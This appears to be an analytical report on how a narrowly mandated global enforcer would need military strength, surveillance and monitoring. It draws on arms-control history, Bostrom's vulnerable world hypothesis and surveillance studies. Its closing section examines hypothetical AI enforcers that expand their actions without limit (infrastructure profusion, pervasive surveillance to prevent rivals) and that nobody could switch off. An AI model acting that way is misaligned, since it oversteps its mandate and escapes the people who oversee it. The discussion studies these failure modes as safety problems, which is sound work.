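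In September 1961, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the general aim in the McCloy–Zorin agreement. It was a joint statement of principles for later negotiations, though Baratta calls it a complete plan. It did provide for a UN peace force and for inspections that no state could veto. Baratta blames its failure on the insecurities and nationalist traditions of a world without order, and recalls that the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy assassination and the Vietnam War drew attention away from it.

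The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield had meanwhile asked a group of specialists to think through Washington's proposal. Bloomfield (1963), in his *Foreword* to their papers, called it "limited world government (without labeling it that)". He suspected that officials had proposed it without fully understanding what it implied. They had not explained what kind of political world such a force could work in, who would serve in it or what it would do from day to day. He thought its command and location might be decisive, because one nation might gain control of the force or seize it.

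### Strategy, basing and command

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, had already complained that people gave little thought to the weapons such an authority would need. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, asked whether the authority would share the weaknesses of existing alliances. One was the doctrine of "massive retaliation", the American threat to answer even limited attacks with nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy a country over a minor breach is hard to believe, even from a force that can destroy any country. Schelling also doubted whether a group of governments would have the resolve to take an "awful collective decision" in response to "nibbling aggression or bland violation".

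The force might also be vulnerable to surprise attack, which raises the strength it needs in peacetime. In the worked example, an enforcer with 1,200 units could beat the united ten, but if they first destroyed a quarter of its units, it would have 900 and would lose. To have more than 1,000 left, it would need to start with at least 1,334.

Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), in Bloomfield's collection, advised against expecting much success in finding an ideal strategy for such a force, since finding one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union was hard enough. It left the question of command open. Schelling wrote that a distrustful political authority might even appoint several generals to rule on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. He also noted that the subject was so sensitive within NATO that the alliance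 could not acknowledge or plan for some contingencies. An international force would probably find this harder still, because the coalition it most needed to plan against might include governments on its own council.

Clark and Sohn tried to prevent any one country from capturing the force. No country could supply more than 3 per cent of its members, so at least 34 nations would have to provide soldiers, and a government that called its citizens home would remove at most 3 per cent of the force. Nationals of the twelve most populous states, among them China, the Soviet Union, India and the United States, could not serve in the top command, and the force could have no bases in those countries. Sohn suggested bases on easily defended islands, including Iceland, Malta, Cyprus and Ceylon. He feared that soldiers might come to worship a single commander as a new Caesar, so he proposed a committee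 of five or seven, preferably all from small nations.

Charles Burton Marshall attacked these safeguards in *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), which came out of a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He argued that the quotas and the ban on bases would cause a wholesale shift of military power away from the countries with the resources for it, and that Clark and Sohn had offered no evidence that this was feasible. He was surprised by so much anxiety over the safety of a force that was supposed to be paramount. He also found no evidence that a committee could command well, or that small nations had enough people with the right experience.

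Marshall thought it far more practical to place the force inside the larger industrial countries, an idea he credited to Schelling. Troops stationed near the factories could occupy them before many weapons were produced, but the host country could surround the troops' barracks. Island bases are harder to seize but are far from the states the force would most need to stop.

The soldiers' loyalty was also a problem. One contributor to Bloomfield's collection suggested the French Foreign Legion as a model for an army with no homeland. Marshall replied that the Legion was thoroughly French. Its senior officers were all French, it served French policy, and many of its foreign recruits hoped for French citizenship. Even so, desertion was a perennial problem. In 1961, the French government decided to disband paratroop battalions that it thought likely to mutiny. Marshall noted that an army can keep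 its command structure while its commanders lose all power over the troops.

Marshall's most damaging argument concerned supplies. Some readers of his manuscript suggested that states could keep their arms factories and patents, provided that they used them only as agents of the world authority. He answered that this would not make the force autonomous, because states could still cripple it by withholding equipment. For no state to be able to challenge it, the force would need an assured hold on factories and materials, and probably on fuel and transport too. A narrow rule about weapons would have given it a part in much of the world's heavy industry. An AI enforcer would face the same problem if it depended on electricity and computer chips that others could withhold.

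Marshall also took up Schelling's point that any force with more than a ceremonial purpose needs a strategy, and that choosing it would become a central concern of world politics. States would have strong reasons to compete for influence over a body that was meant to stay out of most of their affairs. These objections don't prove that a supreme force is impossible, but together they suggest that the number of soldiers is the easier part of the problem, at least when the enforcer depends on people and materials from the states it polices.

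### Whether the enforcer must be able to win

It might be enough for an enforcer to make violations unprofitable, which is closer to Hobbes's standard than certain victory is. Suppose that a state would gain *G* from a forbidden weapon if it succeeded and lose *L* if the enforcer stopped it, and that the enforcer would stop it with probability *q*. A state that cares only about the average result will hold back if

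*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*, which means *q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If a coalition would lose four times as much from a failed violation as it would gain from a successful one, any chance of failure above one in five is enough to deter it. An enforcer could then keep the peace even if it were far too weak to be sure of winning.

A challenge to the enforcer itself is harder to deter than an ordinary breach of its rule, partly because the prize is supremacy. A coalition that defeats the enforcer can break every rule from then on, so its members may expect an enormous gain. If that gain is 99 times what they would lose in defeat, the enforcer's chance of winning must be above 99 per cent to deter them.

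A weaker party can still threaten to hurt the victor. Schelling compared two forces that can punish but not disarm each other to an exchange of hostages, because neither gains much by striking first. In his example, two rivals each feel reasonably safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If each knows what the other has, both can stop building at a modest level. Under the same assumption, an enforcer with slightly more than 500 missiles could feel reasonably safe from a coalition with 1,000, though Schelling warned that such simple calculations are impossible with actual weapons.

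But the enforcer must do more than survive. The coalition's missiles would also deter the enforcer, and a state with a secure means of retaliation could build other forbidden weapons under its protection. Two sides that deter each other form a balance of power, and neither is a singleton. Deterrence can reduce the strength an enforcer needs only if its opponents cannot deter it in return.

Punishment is also of little use against people who expect to die anyway, or after an act that nobody can undo, such as the release of an engineered plague. In those cases the enforcer has to prevent the act. Destroying one laboratory could be enough, so the enforcer may not need to conquer or occupy a country, but it must be able to get through whatever defences surround the laboratory.

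### Disarmament and the race to rearm

An enforcer can also become supreme because everyone else has grown weaker, as the 1961 plan intended. If the ten powers in the worked example kept only five units each, an enforcer with slightly more than 50 units of equal quality could defeat them all. An army that small would look much less alarming than one of 1,000, but it might be no less powerful, because capability depends on the resistance it meets, and the people under it would have less to resist with.

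Low levels of armament make small changes more important. Hobbes observed that when numbers are small, a small addition to one side is enough to win. If its opponents have hidden 15 units, an enforcer with 1,200 units against their declared 1,000 is still well ahead, but one with 60 against 50 would lose. Schelling's 1960 essay similarly argued that arms races might be more violent when they start from lower levels, because an advantage is easier to gain and cheating has larger consequences. He thought Americans had been complacent about Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, because existing arsenals were so large that no single achievement could quite upset the balance.

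In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) asked what would happen if governments gave up their nuclear weapons but kept the ability to make them. He had once remarked that Switzerland does not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Nuclear strength would therefore be better measured by how many weapons a government could produce, and how soon, than by how many it had in stock. The United States had taken about five years to build two weapons. Schelling guessed that India, having already made some, might need a few weeks or less. He added that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. A responsible government would keep some hidden for an emergency, and would have to assume that other governments had done the same.

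Once a major war began or seemed likely, every such government would hurry to rearm before the others. The first to finish might bomb its rivals' laboratories, or threaten a nuclear attack unless they let inspectors find and dismantle their programmes. Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rapid rearmament on high alert and to have targets ready for a first strike. "It would be a nervous world," he wrote. He acknowledged that rivals might instead agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection. He thought the nuclear quiet among the recognised nuclear powers was too valuable to give up for such a race. China has since enlarged its arsenal considerably, so the quiet is less secure than he thought, but the danger of a race to rearm remains.

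Schelling was writing about a world with no armed authority above the states. A well-armed enforcer could destroy the first factory to restart production, and if everyone expected this, fewer governments would try. The enforcer would still have to outmatch whatever its opponents could build before it acted. If a coalition has *C* units now and can add *r* a day, and the enforcer takes *t* days to notice and respond, the enforcer needs more than *C* + *rt* units of equal quality. If the coalition has 50 units and its ten members can each add one a day, a ten-day delay raises the requirement from 50 to 150.

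The enforcer could manage with fewer weapons if it detected rearmament sooner, acted on weaker evidence or limited how fast others could build, but each of these would involve it more deeply in other people's affairs. No fixed margin of strength would last forever, because scientific progress is uneven and a rival might discover a weapon that made the margin worthless. The ability to rearm would give states some protection against an enforcer that abused its position, as militias did for the states in Madison's argument. They would lose that protection if the enforcer could stop any rearmament in time.

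## How much it must see to know when to act

A narrow mandate gives an enforcer fewer things to look for, but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of places it has to look. An enforcer that acts once in fifty years may still have to watch every day, because it cannot know beforehand which day will matter. Similarly, a lifeguard may rescue only one swimmer all summer but has to keep watching all of them. How much an enforcer must observe depends on how many people could break its rule, which may be vastly more than the number who ever do.

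To prevent a violation, the enforcer must notice it and distinguish it from lawful activity while there is still time to act. Noticing it early also reduces the force needed, because the violator has had less time to arm. How closely the enforcer must watch varies greatly with what is prohibited.

### From uranium plants to kitchen tables

A ban on nuclear weapons is among the easier rules to monitor. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are so difficult and expensive to produce that, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons. An enforcer can therefore focus on the plants that make them. Once made, the material is much harder to find.

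The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has long timed its checks by how quickly someone could turn nuclear material into a bomb. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one weapon. Its traditional goal was to detect the loss of that much within a month if it was ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it was still in spent reactor fuel, and within a year if the uranium would first need further enrichment.

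The reasoning applies to any forbidden project. Suppose that a project takes *T* days from its first visible step to completion, that the enforcer checks every *g* days, and that it needs *r* days to respond. Since a violator may begin just after a check, the enforcer can be sure of arriving in time only if

*g* + *r* < *T*

If the project takes 100 days and the response takes 20, checks less than 80 days apart are enough. If the project takes three days and the response takes one, the checks must be less than two days apart. A weapon someone could assemble in an afternoon would require continuous observation, with police or machines stationed near everyone who might build it.

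The inequality assumes that the inspectors recognise what they see. A hall full of uranium centrifuges has few innocent explanations, but a laboratory growing a dangerous virus may be working on a vaccine. To judge the laboratory, the enforcer needs to know what the researchers intend, or at least what they do next, and a photograph of the building shows little of either.

Technology can also change how much an enforcer must see to enforce the same rule. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom advised against research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that uses less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier for nuclear weapons to spread. If such a method became cheap, an enforcer that had watched a few large plants might have to search ordinary warehouses, even though its mandate had not changed.

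An enforcer could sometimes reduce how much it has to monitor by forbidding more. Bostrom suggested that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being free to buy a synthesis machine. The enforcer could then check the companies' orders without entering every biology laboratory, but it would need a second prohibition, against anyone else owning the machines.

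### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper is mainly about dangers that no such arrangement can contain. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass could cause a nuclear explosion. Soon any inventive science student can work out how to do it. In what he calls the *optimistic* version, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, reward informers and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen still destroy many cities.

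He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which is our present one, has these features:

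- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom called these people the "apocalyptic residual".

He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

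Only some black balls would require surveillance of individuals. If the danger were that a few states might be tempted to strike first, a world authority could ban the weapon and inspect those states. If it were pollution that built up slowly, authorities could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. But if a weapon of mass destruction were easy to make, deterrence would not be enough, because even one successful attack would be a catastrophe. Bostrom's answer was "preventive policing", the capacity to intercept with extremely high reliability anyone who begins to prepare such an attack.

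Bostrom argued that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world could not let any state refuse to monitor its citizens, even one whose constitution guaranteed them privacy. But his argument supports suppressing only activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. He was therefore describing something close to a minimal singleton, with a very narrow mandate but surveillance that extends into every home.

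In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage through guns, germs, hacking or similar means. He also worried that very unlikely, extreme scenarios make a bad basis for policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. A trend in the damage small groups can do would be good evidence of growing danger, but its absence is weaker evidence of safety, because the single discovery Bostrom worries about might come without one.

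*on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He offered no survey to support the figure, and it could easily be much too high. He also argued that even halving the residual would probably reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows to within several factors of ten how many such people a new weapon would require. If the number required is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on upwards, the chance that the residual is large enough is proportional to the logarithm of its size. Cutting it from 8,000 to 4,000 then reduces that chance by about 8 per cent. The argument is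 sound if the uncertainty is that wide.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketched a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and may speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Arrests are rare and usually follow repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

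The design has some protections for privacy. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both machines and people supervise the officers. But the cameras capture everything, whatever rule is being enforced. Bostrom noted that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could watch what people type and what appears on their screens.

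Bostrom calculated that if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world economic output. For 8 billion people, the total would be US$1.12 trillion a year. He didn't predict when, or whether, the price would fall that far. He thought the system would plausibly save money overall, since it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But these savings would come from using it against ordinary crime. An enforcer that used it only to prevent mass destruction would pay the full cost and face constant pressure to share the recordings.

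### When nearly every alarm is false

Even an excellent detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something extremely rare. Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing a forbidden weapon this year. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and flags one innocent person in 10,000 will raise 792 true alarms and about 800,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

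In general, if a proportion *p* of those observed are guilty, the detector catches a proportion *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a proportion *f* of the innocent, then

P(guilty, given an alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is one in 10 million. Catching every plotter would add only eight true alarms, which would hardly improve the result. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about one innocent person in 10 million.

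In practice the enforcer would check each alarm before sending anyone armed, as the officers in Bostrom's sketch do. Suppose a second check flags 95 per cent of the real plots that reach it and 1 per cent of the innocent people, and a third check has the same rates for those still flagged.

| After | Real plots still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Real plots missed so far | Share of alarms that are real |
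|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 792 | 800,000 | 8 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A second check | 752 | 8,000 | 48 | About 1 in 12 |
| A third check | 715 | 80 | 85 | About 9 in 10 |

Two further checks turn an almost useless alarm into fairly strong evidence, but they raise the number of missed plots from 8 to 85. That increase might be acceptable for burglary, but it would be terrible if each plot could destroy a city. The checks also take time, which increases *r* in the inequality above and may leave too little time to act before the weapon is finished.

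The improvement depends on the checks making different mistakes. If the detector flags a chemist because she bought unusual ingredients, and the official who reviews her case looks mainly at the same purchases, the second check may clear far fewer than 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged. An interview or a visit to her laboratory would add new evidence but would also intrude further.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system tests each person. The example assumes that the detector wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 over a whole year. A system that watches continuously judges each person many times, and if it made mistakes at that rate every day, it would raise about 292 million false alarms a year. If each took an hour to review, the first review alone would require more than 160,000 full-time staff. To keep the annual rate at one in 10,000, the detector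 could wrongly flag someone only about once in 3.65 million person-days.

Bostrom mentioned the cruder alternative of imprisoning anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting a city-destroying act. He thought that after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the example, acting on the first alarm would mean locking up about 1,010 for each plotter, so the detector alone would fall well short of even that harsh standard, although the second check would easily meet it.

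False alarms are much easier to manage when there are only a small number of large sites to monitor. Suppose 1,000 industrial plants could make a forbidden material and five are doing so. A detector that wrongly flags one compliant plant in a hundred, a rate a hundred times worse than before, gives about ten false alarms and five true ones. Inspectors could visit all fifteen within weeks without having to treat any private citizen as a suspect.

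The example also makes it less clear that a minimal singleton rarely acts. The enforcer arrests 795 people, 80 of them innocent, in a world of 8 billion. But if reviewing someone's private recordings counts as an action, the enforcer acts more than 800,000 times a year.

### A system on standby

An enforcer might build the system and leave it switched off until a serious danger appears. Bostrom argues for building early because such a system would take many years to set up and make reliable, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. He imagines a respected laboratory publishing a result, and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it for mass destruction.

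He accepted that a system on standby carries its own risks, which he called "turnkey totalitarianism". He quoted the writer Julian Sanchez, who described compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities activate only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law scrupulously for years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and very useful to any later government that wanted to turn them against the population, whether out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgement. In this report's terms, the system has great reach and much latent power but a small scope of action.

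Bostrom nevertheless thought that building it might reduce the danger of totalitarianism, because a careful project begun in a calm period might forestall a worse one that governments would rush through after an attack. His paper does not examine the politics that would determine whether this happens. Governments that already had a well-guarded system could still demand a less restricted one after a disaster, and they would have the first system's cameras to build on.

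Cameras on standby also cannot reveal the first plot, because they are off. They help only after someone has learned of the danger by other means, perhaps from a published paper or a failed attack. So a minimal singleton that must stop even the first use of a forbidden weapon has to keep at least part of its system running all the time.

### What watching does by itself

Observation can change what people do even if the observer never intervenes. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed the scale of the agency's online surveillance. Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examines whether people became less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia after these revelations.

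Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched a list of terrorism-related keywords from the US Department of Homeland Security, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. His method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. The jump between the lines at the event measures the immediate effect, and the difference in their slopes measures the change in trend.

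Monthly views fell at once by 995,085, which was over 30 per cent of the total for May 2013. Two conflicts in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the calculation without it and found an immediate drop of just under 25 per cent. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June, but afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month.

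Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent in the same month, so something other than fear explains part of the drop. Subtracting that fall leaves about 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles, twice the 5 per cent fall that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had found in Google searches for sensitive terms. Penney also compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles on less sensitive subjects. Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, lost only about 2 per cent of their views. The comparison with articles on domestic security agencies was less clear. In one version of the analysis, the terrorism articles fell by 26 per cent and the security articles by about 19, though the latter fall was not statistically significant. When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month to resemble the one before it, the figures were 25 and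 7 per cent. The gap between the two groups is therefore between 7 and 18 points, depending on the model, so there is better evidence that an effect exists than there is for any estimate of its size.

The study had no true control group, since everyone could read the news about surveillance. It counted page views, not people, and does not show why any particular reader stayed away. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, noted that the article counts covered only desktop computers while readers were moving to mobile phones. That could explain some of the long decline, but a gradual move to phones does not explain a sudden drop in June well, and it should have affected the comparison articles too.

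Penney also asked 415 people recruited online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This was higher than their ratings of the topics' other privacy risks but below the middle of the scale, which suggests that most people would not avoid the topics, though a minority would.

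Penney found no evidence that the authorities had prosecuted or punished anyone for reading Wikipedia. The surveillance had begun years before 2013, but readers changed their behaviour when they learned about it. An enforcer that relied on deterrence would publicise its surveillance and so produce this effect on purpose, including among people who were only curious about the news.

Evidence from East Germany suggests that the harm can also outlast the surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, the country's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and perhaps 190,000 unofficial informers in a population of about 16 million. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) examined whether the places with the most informers still differed from others after German reunification.

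The Stasi may have sent more spies to places that were already troubled, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore compared nearby places on opposite sides of administrative borders, where the number of spies differed because of how the Stasi organised itself. They combined this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the number of spies but should have no other connection to the outcome. They found that a higher density of spies led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions, as well as lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

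The design is stronger than Penney's for showing cause, provided that the borders did not coincide with other lasting differences between places. It is weaker evidence about an enforcer that only watches, because the Stasi also interrogated and imprisoned people and ruined careers, and Lichter and colleagues could not separate the effects of observation from those of punishment. The Stasi's informers were also friends, colleagues and relatives, which made the surveillance especially destructive of trust. A camera that nobody takes personally might damage trust less, but a system that scans everyone might spread a smaller harm much more widely. Neither study shows what would happen under a permanent system that intervened once in a generation.

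### Watching only what the rule needs

The obvious reply to these worries is that an enforcer with one narrow rule should collect only the information that the rule requires. A dog trained to find explosives can signal that a suitcase contains them without revealing the owner's letters or medicines, while a human search reveals everything in the case. If all monitoring could work like the dog, an enforcer could observe everyone and still learn very little about them.

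Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They define structured transparency in terms of who can know what, when, and for what purpose. One difficulty is that information comes in bundles. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address. Another is that anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else.

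Their framework has five components, which an enforcer's monitoring system might use as follows:

| Component | What it would mean for an enforcer |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Computers analyse a laboratory's records without anyone at the enforcer reading them |
| Output privacy | The answer does not allow the enforcer to work out the rest of the records |
| Input verification | The enforcer can confirm that the laboratory supplied genuine records |
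| Output verification | Both sides can confirm that the computers ran the agreed analysis |
| Flow governance | The parties settle who may see the answer or change the rules, so that nobody can do so alone |

Cryptography can already do some of this. Secure multi-party computation, for instance, lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden from the others. Bostrom considered a similar arrangement for his surveillance system. Several independent parties would have to approve its operation, and each official would see only what a decision required, with names and other details removed where possible. He thought there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its job very well and still resists misuse to some extent. He also listed ways it could fail. Someone might subvert the project while building it, its flaws might become apparent only after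 a period of normal use, and even a perfect system might inspire imitations without the same safeguards.

Structured transparency helps least where a violation is hard to define. A program can search DNA orders for known dangerous sequences and report only the matches, but this doesn't work for a new pathogen that nobody has described. To catch one, the enforcer would need a broader and vaguer test, which would raise more false alarms and require more people to look at private records to resolve them. Hiding data also doesn't restrain an enforcer that owns the sensors and could install different software. The protection therefore depends largely on who must approve such a change and whether they can refuse.

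Large AI projects are a promising case for narrow monitoring because, like uranium plants, they are hard to hide. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. A draft treaty on superintelligence would rely on these physical requirements to make monitoring possible. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) studied how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, without exposing commercial or military secrets. They proposed six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

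The layers are useful together because a state would have to get past all of them to hide a violation. If each of the six had an even chance of exposing it and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98 per cent. They may not be independent in practice, since a government that can intimidate its engineers might defeat all three layers that depend on people. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could *eventually* verify such rules in this way. They cautioned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, that serious research problems remained, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

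Such monitoring also works only while the forbidden projects need many chips. If better methods halved the number needed each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 in five years and about 100 in ten. A hundred chips fit in a few cabinets in an ordinary office. The enforcer would then have to track far smaller purchases and inspect far more buildings, and if the number kept falling, it would eventually have to know what people were doing on their own computers.

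## Why an AI with a narrow goal may still act broadly

A goal that fits in one sentence can still give an AI reasons to do a great many things. People usually stop working on a task once they are fairly sure it is finished, because they are tired or have something else to do. An AI that cares only about the task has no other use for its time, so it may keep working after that point. If it can also defeat any coalition and see into every laboratory, the scope of its actions may keep growing even though its mandate stays narrow.

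### Infrastructure profusion

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered programmers who ask a superintelligent AI for one million paperclips and expect it to stop when it has made them. He argued that a reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, since it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. Counting again or building better sensors therefore has a higher expected value than stopping. Bostrom called the result infrastructure profusion, because the AI turns more and more of the world into equipment for a goal it has almost certainly achieved. A smaller target doesn't help, and *Superintelligence 12*, the online reading group's guide to this part of the book, makes the same point with ten paperclips.

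Suppose the AI scores 1 if the paperclips exist and 0 if they do not, so its expected score is its probability of success. After the first count, it is 99.9 per cent sure. If each recount halves the remaining doubt, the second count raises its expected score to 99.95 per cent and the third to 99.975 per cent. The gains shrink but never reach zero. Because the score ignores steel, electricity and inconvenience to people, even a tiny gain justifies any amount of them.

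The argument applies to an AI that compares all available plans and chooses the one with the highest expected score. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an AI with a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalises plans with excessively wide effects. A machine that follows a fixed procedure and then halts might leave a few paperclips uncounted and do no harm. But an enforcer faces opponents who change their methods, so its designers will probably want an AI that searches for plans the designers did not think of.

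Mistakes also matter more in an enforcer than in most machines, because nobody else would be strong enough to switch it off. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on Bostrom's argument explains that if an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, even a minor error in its goals could be catastrophic.

### Preventing any rival

The instruction "prevent any rival from arising" applies everywhere and has no end date, and it gives an AI nothing to count, as a goal of making paperclips would. Goertzel's AI Nanny had a similar instruction among its tasks. An AI with this goal must also decide what could become a rival, including companies, governments, alliances and perhaps a gifted student. Since it is easier to stop a rival early, the AI has a reason to act long before anyone breaks a rule.

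In this example, an enforcer estimates that responding only to open violations leaves a 10 per cent chance that a rival will arise this century and start a war that kills all 8 billion people. Each further measure cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was.

| What the enforcer does | Chance of a rival this century | Expected deaths that the added measure prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to open violations | 10% | – |
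| Also inspects every large data centre and weapons plant | 1% | 720 million |
| Also approves every sale of advanced chips and reads engineers' messages | 0.1% | 72 million |
| Also watches every computer and decides who may study what | 0.01% | 7.2 million |

An AI that cared only about rivals would take every measure in the table and look for another. Giving it other values would restrain it less than one might expect. If it considered each added measure as bad as a million deaths, it would still end up watching every computer, because that prevents 7.2 million expected deaths. It would stop only when the next tenfold reduction in risk would prevent just 720,000. The figures are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever the feared loss is vast compared with the harm of one more intrusion. Human security services face the same temptation, but they are also limited by their budgets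 and the hours their staff can work.

### A stopping threshold

The obvious fix is to tell the AI what level of risk is low enough. It might be told to reduce the chance of a rival this century to 1 per cent and then do no more. In the example, it would inspect data centres and weapons plants but leave engineers' messages alone.

The AI stops when its estimate of the risk reaches 1 per cent, but that estimate may be wrong. If it is ten times too high, the AI will think that inspections leave a 10 per cent risk and will go on to read everyone's messages, although the true risk is already 1 per cent. If it is ten times too low, the AI will not even begin inspections when the true risk is 10 per cent. The estimate would be hard to check against experience, because a century without a rival is likely whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent. A discovery that made dangerous weapons cheaper would also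 raise the estimate and lead to further intrusions.

The risk threshold must also specify a time period. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a century. Keeping the risk for the whole century to 1 per cent requires a yearly risk of about 0.01 per cent. If the limit applies to the entire future, no constant yearly risk above zero can meet it, so the enforcer would have to become ever more thorough.

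Designers worried about bad estimates might require the AI to be 99.9 per cent sure that the risk is below the threshold. The AI would then have a reason to keep gathering evidence, much as the paperclip maker keeps recounting. A threshold also leaves open which adequate plan the AI chooses. Watching every computer brings the risk below 1 per cent, so the instruction permits it. To rule it out, the designers would have to tell the AI to prefer the least intrusive plan that works, and define "intrusive".

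### Tasks that end

Yudkowsky proposes giving the AI jobs that have an end. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad abilities like a person's) that follows a series of human orders. Each order must be achievable with limited effort and resources, and further effort after that should not improve the AI's score. Bostrom calls such an AI a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range goals.

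A genie has several advantages over a sovereign. It can ask its users what they meant, before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the task at hand, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. It is hard to explain "cure cancer" to a machine in a way that rules out killing the patients, but this may be easier than explaining everything that people value. Arbital describes the difference as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The main disadvantage of a genie is that its users can order anything they like, so they face temptation for as long as they have it.

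The AI's subgoals have to be limited as well as its main goal. An Alignment Forum entry on limiting AI describes "taskishness" as wanting or trying to do only a bounded amount at every level of the machine's internal organisation. An order to inspect one laboratory is bounded, but if the AI pursues it through a subgoal of being certain that the inspection missed nothing, that subgoal is as open-ended as the goal of maximising paperclips.

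LessWrong's *Minimality principle*, which Yudkowsky last edited in 2017, adds the rule that the first advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop later AIs from destroying the world. By this he meant the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking, even if its physical actions look riskier. For instance, designers might let an AI search freely for solutions within one field, such as chemistry, but make it ask permission before searching across every field at once, and have people check the results. By this standard, bombing a weapons plant could be a safer task for an AI than persuading its owners to close it, because persuasion requires a much deeper understanding of people. The principle could therefore favour an enforcer that takes fewer kinds of action but more severe ones.

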